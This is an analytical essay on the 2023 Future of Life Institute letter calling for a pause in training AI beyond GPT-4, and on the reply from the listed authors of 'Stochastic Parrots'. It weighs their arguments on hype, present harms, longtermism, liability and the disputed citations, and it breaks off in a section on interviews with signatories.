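# The AI ethics researchers' reply to the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

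## The pause letter and the researchers who answered it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. FLI asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. On 31 March four researchers whose work the letter cites, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, but they thought the letter as a whole spread fear, exaggerated the power of AI and ignored harm that AI companies were already doing.

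### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens with the premise that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. A footnote lists twelve books and papers in support. The drafters then claimed that current systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and an early study of the model, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They also wrote that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control.

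The drafters then asked four questions. Should we let machines fill our information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should we automate away all jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might in time "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should we risk losing control of our civilisation? The first describes something people could already do with the chatbots of 2023 and the last concerns the fate of the species, but the drafters did not separate the two kinds of worry. They did not answer the questions, but concluded that such choices should not fall to "unelected tech leaders". They wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to expect positive effects and manageable risks, with stronger justification for systems that could have greater effects. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to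 get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power behind them, and FLI replied that this point had come.

The letter's central request is for an immediate pause of at least six months, which should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. The letter also calls for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange the pause quickly.

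The letter includes no method of verification and no measure of what makes one system "more powerful" than another. Mitchell raised the lack of a measure with the press (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Other research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. FLI expected the request to apply to only "a very small pool of actors".

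Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard is stricter than the precedent cited in the letter's footnote. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Some readers who shared FLI's fears objected to this passage. In *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, one commenter declined to sign partly because he did not believe that any audit or protocol could prove future systems safe to that degree. Another noted the words "at least" before "six months", which meant a signatory could read the letter as support for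 a pause with no fixed end.

Alongside the pause, FLI wanted developers and policymakers to speed up work on governance. The letter names seven measures as a minimum:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real media from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
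- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical AI safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

Several of these proposals have nothing to do with superhuman machines. A liability rule or a watermark would be just as useful against someone using a 2023 chatbot to commit fraud. The four researchers said they agreed with part of the list.

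The letter ends with the prospect of a long "AI summer" in which humanity benefits from existing systems while society adapts. The drafters point out that society has paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. Their examples, in the last footnote, are human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism, often a pathogen, new abilities).

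### Who wrote it, who signed it, and when

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign it.

The May PDF edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists prominent signatories from varied backgrounds, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, signed as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, although the request to stop applied to their own employer. So did Alan Winfield,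 a professor of robot ethics, and Raja Chatila, who works on the ethics of technology. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that nobody from OpenAI signed.

Some signatories did not fully agree with the letter. Marcus told Reuters that the letter was imperfect but right in spirit. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, signed and then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.

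The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and FLI marks its anniversary on that day, but the public saw it about a week later. DAIR gives Tuesday 28 March as the publication date, and Vice also gives Tuesday. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) appeared in *Fortune* early the next morning. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to the 29th. The dates differ partly because FLI had shared the text privately under embargo, and someone posted it on social media before FLI was ready. Most plausibly, 22 March is the date of the document and 28 to 29 March the date of its release. The four authors therefore replied within three days of the release, on Friday 31 March.

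The leak also allowed people to add false names. Vice found that impostors had signed as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. LeCun opposed the letter. The LessWrong commenters spotted Xi's entry at once because it misspelled his country as the "Poeple's Republic of China", and they complained that FLI had published names without checking them first. FLI blamed malicious additions, improved its procedure and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

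This episode probably explains why counts of the signatures differ so widely. Kahn reported over 1,100 on the Wednesday morning. By Friday the four authors put the number at more than 2,000, as did Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* cited a *Guardian* figure of about 1,800. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000 that same Friday. According to Vice, FLI had stopped displaying new signatures while it verified each one. If so, reporters were counting only the displayed signatures, while FLI was including those it had received but not yet posted.

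Later figures fit this reading. FLI's PDF lists 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, fewer than the figure in the newsletter five weeks earlier, as one would expect if checking removed some. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that it had more than 30,000 signatures, and FLI's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. One article has put the total at over 50,000, far above any of these FLI counts.

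### Existential risk, longtermism and two research communities

Much of the dispute depends on a few terms that insiders use without explanation. One is "existential risk", the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are common examples. In the AI version, people would build systems more capable than themselves, fail to make those systems pursue human aims, and then be unable to switch them off or correct them. The letter's last two "Should we" questions describe this kind of risk, though the phrase "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes.

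Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, the people still to be born may vastly outnumber those alive today. If their lives count as much as ours, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh a large benefit to the living. Critics answer that this reasoning can make almost any present suffering look minor. Vice called longtermism "a kind of secular religion" of the Silicon Valley elite, a hostile description but typical of its opponents. Someone who expects dangerous AI within twenty years can fear for people now alive and have no view about the year 10,000, so signing the pause letter is not by itself evidence of longtermism.

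The AI ethics research community studies how automated systems and the firms that own them affect people, for example through discrimination in hiring or policing, surveillance, the working conditions of data labelers, and the use of artists' work without consent. Its members tend to ask who holds power over a system and who is harmed by it. The AI safety community studies how to keep increasingly capable systems reliable and under human control. Much of its work is on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and many of its members do this work partly because of existential risk.

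The two communities overlap. Winfield and Chatila signed the pause letter, and its first footnote cites both work on the social harms of language models and books on superintelligence. Still, the communities developed largely separately, and by 2023 they were competing for the attention of the same journalists and legislators.

### The four authors and *Stochastic Parrots*

All four respondents worked on AI ethics. Gebru is a computer scientist who had led ethics research at Google and then founded DAIR. Bender was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Mitchell, who had also led ethical AI research at Google, was chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* describes McMillan-Major as a linguist, and in 2021 she listed the University of Washington as her affiliation.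 Although the statement appeared on DAIR's website, the four were connected by a paper they had written together, not by working at DAIR.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked of language models, "How big is too big?" They define a language model as a system trained to predict a piece of text from the text around it. These models had been growing fast. BERT, which the paper lists under 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and 16 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, in 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters. The paper surveys existing research, without new experiments, and argues that several kinds of problems grow with model size.

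"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with the energy and money used to train large language models. An earlier study had estimated that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The paper objected partly on grounds of fairness, because people in the Maldives or Sudan suffer early from climate change while the biggest models serve speakers of English, not Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

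The researchers also objected that training data drawn from the internet is skewed, however large the sample. OpenAI had chosen web pages for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters can make the skew worse. One large dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost much of what gay and transgender people write about themselves. The researchers recommended collecting only as much data as a team can afford to document.

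The title comes from their argument that a language model trains only on the form of language and has no access to what the words are about. It stitches together sequences of words according to their probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning because they cannot help treating fluent text as the expression of someone's intention. Most of the harms in the paper follow from this. Models repeat and amplify the prejudice in their data, extremists can generate recruitment material cheaply, and users may trust a fluent but false translation. The authors cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". None of these harms requires the model to be intelligent. Bender made the same point in 2023 when she objected to FLI's citation, writing that the risks in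 the paper had never been about "too powerful AI".

The authors urged researchers to weigh costs before building, consult the people a system might harm, and look for research directions other than larger models. They also asked whether developers could watermark generated text so that others could detect it, but they did not work out a proposal. FLI later included watermarking in its list.

The paper became famous before it was published, because of what happened at Google. Bender (2022) gives her account in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a lecture on the paper. The project began with private Twitter messages between her and Gebru, who then worked at Google, and four of Gebru's colleagues there joined. The draft passed Google's internal approval before it was submitted in October 2020. In late November the company asked Gebru to retract it or remove the Google employees' names.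 She asked what exactly the objection was and protested the company's treatment of her team. Bender's entry for 2 December is "Google fires Dr. Gebru". Mitchell began to document the affair and press colleagues for an apology, and Bender dates Mitchell's dismissal to 19 February 2021. Bender is a party to the dispute, and her lecture does not set out Google's reasons.

The conference accepted the paper on 22 December, but Google still would not let its employees appear as authors. Seven people had contributed, and the title page omits three of them, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Mitchell, who was still at Google when the final version was due in January, is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", so FLI's 2023 footnote cites a "Shmitchell, S." This is why Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell are called the paper's "listed" authors. DAIR's *Stochastic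 Parrots Day* uses that phrase for an event on 17 March 2023, at which they and their guests looked back on the two years since publication and concluded that many of the harms they had warned of had occurred. The pause letter was public eleven days later, and their paper was the first work cited in its footnotes.

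## What the four authors argued

In the summary at the top of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell mainly argued that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. They wanted readers to look at what companies were already doing to particular people, rather than at FLI's question of what future machines might do to humanity.

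The short statement makes claims about what AI can do, what FLI believes, how words affect readers and who should hold power. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone who expects machines to outdo people at most tasks within a few years can still accept much of the statement.

### What they accepted, and what they called hype

The authors said they agreed with a number of FLI's recommendations, such as provenance and watermarking systems, and had proposed them in 2021. However, their 2021 paper only raised watermarking as a question, in a passage about speech recognition. The authors also agreed with FLI that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the decisions at stake.

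They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals. AI hype means claims that overstate what AI systems can do or are about to do, and the authors cited two of FLI's phrases as examples, "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence". Warnings can also be hype, as Bender explained in Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), an interview published three days after the statement. She said that warning that a product might turn into a "world-ending monster" implies that the company behind it has made something extraordinarily powerful. She called such talk a distraction and a sales technique.

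The footnotes in FLI's letter gave the charge some support. Both works cited on the abilities of current systems came from companies with a stake in them, one from OpenAI and the other from researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. A company's claims about its product may still be true, but readers had reason to want an independent check.

The charge of hype holds only if the systems of 2023 were much weaker than FLI suggested and far stronger ones were not close. The authors asserted this in their statement by calling the minds "imagined" and the risks "hypothetical", but they did not argue for it there. The argument is in the 2021 paper, where Bender and her co-authors held that language models do not understand language. Researchers who removed accidental clues from tests that models had been passing found that the models had relied on those clues.

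That evidence came from models older than GPT-4, and it was more about understanding than performance. FLI's claim was partly about performance on tasks, and a machine can beat people at a task without understanding it. A reader in March 2023 could therefore accept the whole 2021 paper and still be unsure whether FLI had exaggerated.

### Three harms and an ideology

The authors' case centred on three harms that they said were already under way. They argued that the letter addressed none of them, which FLI's defenders disputed.

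The four authors listed "worker exploitation and massive data theft" first, and said that both served products that profit a handful of entities. "Theft" was their own judgement, not a court's. They also mentioned workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of generative systems, and artists who see companies take their work for profit.

The second harm they named was the explosion of synthetic media, or software-generated text, images and sound. They wrote that it reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the "information ecosystem". According to the 2021 paper, the oppression can reinforce itself because people publish a model's prejudiced output and developers then train later models on it.

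Bender described the second effect to Marketplace. She called a chatbot's output "noninformation", because the program picks likely next words and does not look anything up. The output is usually plausible, which makes its errors harder to catch. Her interviewer had asked a chatbot about recent bank failures and noticed the wrong dates only because she had reported on the subject. People who need the answer are less able to check it. Bender pointed out that Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had quickly banned text from ChatGPT, because the site is useful only if readers can rely on the answers. She feared that as such text spread, people would also lose trust in reliable sources.

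The third harm was the concentration of power in a few hands, which the authors said worsens social inequality. They left out the energy use of large models, the first concern of their 2021 paper. They included labour exploitation and the taking of data, which are not among the costs and risks in that paper's conclusion. The 2023 list focuses more on the conduct of companies and less on the size of models than the 2021 paper did.

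None of these harms requires an intelligent machine, and all of them would continue even if no one trained another large model after GPT-4. This was the authors' best reason for thinking that a pause on larger models missed the point. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was a privilege "some of us don't have".

The authors also argued that FLI's priorities came from its longtermism, which they called a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of deployed systems. They said FLI was broadly aligned with a vision in which people become radically enhanced "posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

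Numbers of that size make the reasoning powerful. If ten trillion people might one day live, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives in expectation, and no campaign for better working conditions could match that. Scholars who are not hostile to the idea describe it similarly. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, one of the papers FLI cited, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explained that even a very unlikely catastrophe of this kind can justify great effort because the possible loss is so large.

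Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, argued in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) as the thing that would save humanity. According to Torres, billionaires believed them, companies set out to build AGI, and then the same people became alarmed by the speed of progress. The four authors saw "utopia" and "apocalypse" as products of the same belief, which helps explain why they dismissed both in one sentence.

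The charge of longtermism may well be right about where FLI's concerns came from, but it is weaker as an objection to the letter. FLI did not appeal to trillions of future people in the letter, and its forecast could be right even if its hopes for the distant future were strange. The authors could have dropped the charge without weakening any of their other arguments, and even with it they still needed to show that the feared systems were remote.

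### Software described as a mind

The authors also argued that when well-known scientists describe the software as a "digital mind", they strengthen readers' existing tendency to see intention in fluent text. The 2021 paper traces this tendency to ordinary conversation, where we understand a speaker by forming a picture of what that person believes and intends. The authors said the illusion leads people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT uncritically and to hold the program responsible for what the company did.

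There is some evidence for the first consequence, but it concerns fluent text rather than FLI's vocabulary. The 2021 paper cites research showing that more fluent machine translation changes how adequate readers believe the translation to be, so fluency can lead readers to trust a text more than they should. FLI's drafters, however, called large models unpredictable black boxes that not even their makers could reliably control, and a reader who believed this would have had little reason to trust what ChatGPT said. The argument applies better to companies that give a chatbot a friendly personality than to a letter that presented chatbots as dangerous.

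Bender proposed changing the vocabulary. She told Marketplace that she recommended replacing "artificial intelligence" with Stefano Quintarelli's term "systematic approaches to learning algorithms and machine inferences", because it shortens to SALAMI and nobody would ask whether a SALAMI has emotions or good morals. She was still making the argument in January 2026, when, according to *Media*, her list of her public writing, she and Nanna Inie published *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*.

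The authors' argument about blame is stronger and needs fewer assumptions. They write that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". A company decides to collect the data, train the model, release it and charge for it. The model cannot pay damages, lose a licence or explain itself to a court. The company should therefore answer for any injury the model's output causes.

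This argument does not depend on the program having limited abilities. If AI systems turned out to be very capable, their builders would be responsible for more. The authors tied the argument to their denial that the machine has a mind, but it would hold without that denial. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for its bite even though the dog has a mind of its own, and employers are often responsible for what their employees do at work.

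Bender and her co-authors had already warned in their 2021 paper that synthetic text can enter a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for it. In 2023 the authors demanded that companies be held accountable for what their systems produce. The Future of Life Institute also included liability among its seven measures, but its wording illustrates the authors' complaint. It wrote of liability for "AI-caused harm", which attributes the harm to the AI without mentioning the company responsible.

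Capability does matter in one respect, because if FLI was right that developers cannot predict what their systems will do, a company could plead that it had no way to foresee an injury. The authors' position leaves little room for that plea. They placed the burden of making tools safe on the companies that build and deploy them, and a company that releases a product it cannot predict has chosen to do so. They did not work out how to divide responsibility among the developer of a model, a business that builds a service on it and a customer who misuses the service.

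Liability is also limited because it usually takes effect after an injury, when there is a claimant and a court. If humanity lost control of its civilisation, which is FLI's worst fear, there might be neither. A person can hold companies fully accountable for their products and still want limits on what they may build.

### Who should decide, and whether the path is fixed

The authors agreed with FLI that tech leaders should not make these decisions, but added that academics enjoying an "AI summer" should not make them either. They said most of these academics depend on Silicon Valley for money. The phrase "AI summer" comes from the end of FLI's letter, but researchers also use it for a boom in funding and confidence.

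The authors then listed those who should have a say:

- immigrants who face "digital border walls"
- women whom others force to wear specific clothing
- workers traumatised by filtering the output of generative systems
- artists whose work companies have taken
- gig workers who struggle to pay their bills

The authors did not explain the second example, but they probably meant governments using cameras and face recognition to enforce dress codes. Border surveillance, dress codes and gig work have little to do with large language models. A system can do serious damage in these settings with far less computing power than GPT-4, so FLI's proposed pause would not have stopped it.

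The demand continues the 2021 paper, which urged developers to consult everyone a system might affect, including people who never use it, before committing to a design. It rests on the moral premise that people are entitled to influence decisions that seriously affect them, and does not depend on any claim about how powerful AI is. By itself it does not favour the authors' priorities over FLI's, because if advanced AI did endanger everyone, everyone would be entitled to a say about that too, including the people on the authors' list.

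Finally, the authors objected to what they read as the letter's claim that society must "adapt" to a technological future that was already settled. They answered that the race towards larger systems is "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", but a series of decisions driven by the profit motive. They argued that society could ask for machines that work for people, and that regulation should shape what companies do. The 2021 paper had ended with a similar question, whether ever larger language models are "inevitable or necessary".

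The authors had some grounds for reading the letter as treating AI's path as fixed. The drafters wrote of the disruptions that AI "will cause", as if these were certain, and of giving society "a chance to adapt". A six-month pause would also affect the speed of AI development more than its direction. But other parts of the letter show that the drafters thought the path could be changed. FLI wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they could be confident of good effects, a condition that might never be met. It wanted research redirected towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. It also named technologies that society had stopped and added that "we can do so here".

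The two sides were closer on this point than they appear in the statement. Both thought that people could change the course of AI development and that the companies would not do so unprompted. FLI blamed a race between laboratories, while the four authors blamed the pursuit of profit. These explanations are compatible, since companies race partly because they expect the winner to profit.

### The footnote on eugenics

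In their only footnote, the authors objected that FLI had listed eugenics as "only" potentially catastrophic. They called it a real and harmful practice that began in the 19th century and continues today.

The letter's sentence reads, "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society." Its footnote lists eugenics as one of four examples. FLI was therefore presenting eugenics as something society had been right to stop. The authors added the word "only". Nobody could fairly take the passage as a defence of eugenics, and the authors did not quite claim that it was one.

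Still, FLI chose its example badly. "Potentially" suits a technology whose worst effects have not yet happened, but governments had already sterilised large numbers of people against their will under eugenic laws in the 20th century. "Hit pause" is also wrong if, as the authors maintained, the practice never ended, and it is an odd phrase for something that nobody should resume. The footnote fits the authors' wider complaint that FLI looked at possible disasters and missed actual ones. It is evidence of careless drafting, but too slight to establish what FLI's staff believed about eugenics.

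### The quarrel over the citation

The authors were also angry that FLI had used their paper to support the letter. Bender objected first, writing in a Twitter thread in late March that the paper was about large language models and did not discuss hypothetical systems with human-competitive intelligence. Reuters reported that she called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Gebru complained, in ForkLog's *Experts criticise plan to pause AI research*, that FLI cited the paper while mostly claiming the opposite of what it argues, since the paper warns against inflated claims about AI.

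"The opposite" is accurate about capability. FLI saw systems that were starting to rival people, while the 2021 paper denies that language models understand anything. It is much less accurate about what to do. The paper urges the field to back off from "the path of ever larger" language models, and FLI called for "stepping back" from the race to "ever-larger" models. This similarity helps explain why the drafters thought the paper supported their letter.

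Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected for a different reason. She and Benjamin Bucknall had argued in a 2022 paper that existing AI can be an existential risk factor. They took the term from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one, without being one itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

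Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described several ways current AI could lead to catastrophe. Rivalry over AI could raise tension between states and push developers to neglect safety. Surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods could weaken the response to a pandemic or to climate change. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that AI does not have to reach human-level intelligence to make such risks worse. She added that some very important risks are not existential and never get "Hollywood-level attention".

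According to Fox Business, she agreed with some of the letter's points but disagreed with its use of her research. In their paper, she and Bucknall wrote that some risks from AGI were valid and deserved attention, and they hoped to connect research on present harms with research on existential risk. Two of the statement's three harms, the damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power, closely resemble the two trends that they treated as routes to catastrophe. If they are right, work on those present harms may also reduce existential risk.

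Max Tegmark, FLI's president, defended the citations. He told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter or that FLI endorses all their views. He added that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter. He said it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating if they happened. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a risk merely because it is hypothetical, since people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosophical essay, extends the point by treating the dismissal of catastrophic AI risk as a failure to think in terms of risk management, and recommends handling short-term and long-term risks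 together. But Hendrycks was defending a more cautious claim than FLI had made, because the letter's drafters wrote that human-competitive AI was arriving. His answer also does not address whether FLI had cited the 2021 paper correctly.

Some of the irritation came from the paper being listed first. The first footnote lists its twelve works alphabetically, from Bender to Weidinger, so the order doesn't reflect any special reliance on the paper.

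Tegmark's own test settles most of the question. The footnoted sentence is the letter's opening premise about the dangers of human-competitive AI, which FLI presented "as shown by extensive research". Bender and Gebru publicly refused to endorse the use of their paper for this premise, and nothing in the paper commits them to it. The closest passage is in the conclusion, where they warned that applications built to mimic humans believably bring a "risk of extreme harms", which supports the part about profound risks. But a system can mimic a person convincingly without rivaling a person's intelligence, and the paper argues that readers confuse the two, so FLI should not have cited it for this sentence.

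FLI's citation of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen is easier to defend. They warned that the result could be catastrophic if competing developers cut corners on safety until they reached AGI. That is close to what FLI wrote, although Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mainly argued that the danger does not depend on AGI.

Most of the other works cited for the sentence concern more advanced systems. They include books by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Tegmark himself, and they support the claim that such systems *can* pose profound risks, even without these two papers. But "shown" is too strong, and "argued" would have been accurate, because much of this literature, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observed, starts by assuming capabilities that no system yet has and then works out what could go wrong.

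The Future of Life Institute could have avoided the quarrel by leaving out the words "with human-competitive intelligence". All four authors could have accepted the claim that AI systems can pose profound risks to society, and the 2021 paper would have been good evidence for it. The institute still cites the paper in the letter on its website.

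## How supporters of the pause replied

Supporters of the pause mostly defended it against critics in general, without naming the four authors. The closest to a direct reply was Tegmark's defence of how FLI had cited their paper. But several supporters responded to the charge that the letter neglected people whom AI companies were already harming. FLI answered it in a document dated the same day as the statement, and Bengio was still answering it in 2024. The supporters' case for a pause relied on an argument about competition, which the four authors touched on only when they blamed the profit motive.

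### Why the laboratories would have to stop together

Supporters started from the claim that the laboratories did not understand what they were building. Developers choose the data and the training method, but they find out what a large model can do only by testing it after training. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper on people who signed the letter, reports that Stuart Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, first author of the *Sparks* study, whether GPT-4 had developed its own internal goals. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Russell told the story in the *Guardian* two days after the statement appeared. He conceded that GPT-4 had a limited ability to form and carry out complex plans, but thought nobody could be sure that later models would have the same limit.

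Supporters argued that competition prevents laboratories from being careful and studying their current models for longer before training bigger ones. Two companies might both rather slow down together than race, but if one slowed down alone, it would lose customers and investors to the other, so both keep going. Tegmark blamed pressures like these, which push people to act in ways they didn't choose, and called them "Moloch", after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

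The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that the laboratories would probably like a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to continue. Bengio made a similar argument in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, soon after he signed the letter. He thought less cautious companies had gained an advantage since the release of ChatGPT, and he suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for rules that would bind everyone.

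A credible public commitment could work if each company would gladly pause once it knew that the others had. But a company that would rather continue while its rivals pause has a reason to break its promise, and probably only a government could make it keep one. FLI hoped for the first situation but prepared for the second by asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not quickly agree to pause.

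Some signatories doubted that companies would pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, told Struckman and Kupiec that building AGI was a once-in-a-lifetime chance, and he doubted that people who saw it that way would let researchers or ethicists stop them. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to keep to it. The letter did not explain how to verify a pause, which is a serious gap because rivals who distrust each other need a way to check that the others have stopped.

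FLI also replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. But the letter asked for "at least" six months, and FLI admitted in the same FAQ that the governance measures it wanted would take longer. It hoped the pause would create the political will for them. Bengio likewise said at a press conference, according to Mila, that six months would not be enough but "we have to start somewhere".

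FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for continuing safely. The example shows that researchers can pause their work and resume it, but it is weaker evidence about whether companies will, since the biologists were not competing to sell a product to the public.

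The argument about competition does not depend on superhuman machines or trillions of future people. *Navigating AI Risks* is a newsletter for policymakers that launched on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risk. It summarised five reasons for slowing down, only one of which was existential risk. The others were to avoid a race to the bottom, give society time to adapt, develop basic laws, and prepare for foreseeable misuse such as disinformation and hacking.

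### FLI's answer on present harms

In the FAQ, FLI answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the letter meant it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, adverse effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage. It called these harms "deeply concerning" and thanked the people who bring them to light. It also named work it had supported, including the EU's AI Act, American action against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons. FLI said the two kinds of problem "are not mutually exclusive challenges".

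FLI did not mention the statement, and it may have had other critics in mind. Bender had already objected on Twitter, and on 29 March Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had published an essay whose title, as Struckman and Kupiec cite it, said the letter ignored "the real risks". FLI also said it would keep updating the FAQ, so the date at the top does not show when it wrote each answer.

The answer is credible as a description of FLI's own views, because FLI could point to particular laws and negotiations. It is a weaker defence of the letter, which reached a far larger audience than the FAQ. Even the FAQ's longer list leaves out the taking of artists' work. "Adverse impact on labor" could refer to the traumatised workers the four authors had in mind or to people who lose their jobs to machines.

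Saying that the two concerns are "not mutually exclusive" also answers only part of the complaint. One person can worry about both kinds of harm, and one regulator can deal with both, but the four authors were complaining about how people divide their attention in practice. Introducing a later interview with Bengio, Obsolete's interviewer conceded that many people who work on existential risk do not really focus on the immediate harms. FLI offered no evidence that the public or legislators would do any better.

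### Did the letter address present harms?

The four authors wrote in DAIR's statement that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI systems, and named three. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as addressing a harm, since FLI could mention a problem without proposing anything to reduce it. The table sets each harm beside the closest words in the letter so that readers can check the claim.

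| Harm in the statement | Nearest words in the letter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Worker exploitation and "massive data theft" | None. The question about automating away "all the jobs" is about workers whom machines replace | Absent |
| Synthetic media that reproduces oppression and endangers the information ecosystem | "propaganda and untruth"; "provenance and watermarking systems to help distinguish real from synthetic" | Partly covered: a remedy for deception, nothing on prejudice |
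| Concentration of power in a few hands | Decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" | One line, with no remedy aimed at it |

The four authors were right about workers and artists. The Future of Life Institute wrote nothing in its letter about the people who label data or filter violent text, or about the consent of those whose work companies use for training. Its proposal for liability might help some of these people, but nothing suggests that the drafters had them in mind.

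The ethics researchers overstated their case on synthetic media. Two sentences earlier, they had praised FLI's proposal for distinguishing real media from synthetic. They could fairly answer that a watermark does not make a racist image less racist, and FLI's letter mentions neither bias nor discrimination. But the proposal does address part of the harm.

The line about tech leaders concerns who makes decisions, which is one aspect of concentrated power. The ethics researchers quoted it with approval. New regulators might also restrain large companies, but FLI proposed nothing about ownership, market dominance or who receives the profits. The researchers would have been accurate had they written that the letter addresses *few* of the ongoing harms, and only thinly.

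### Interviews with people who signed

The authors were also dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of these professionals why they had signed. They wrote their paper for a course in spring 2023, and it was not peer-reviewed.

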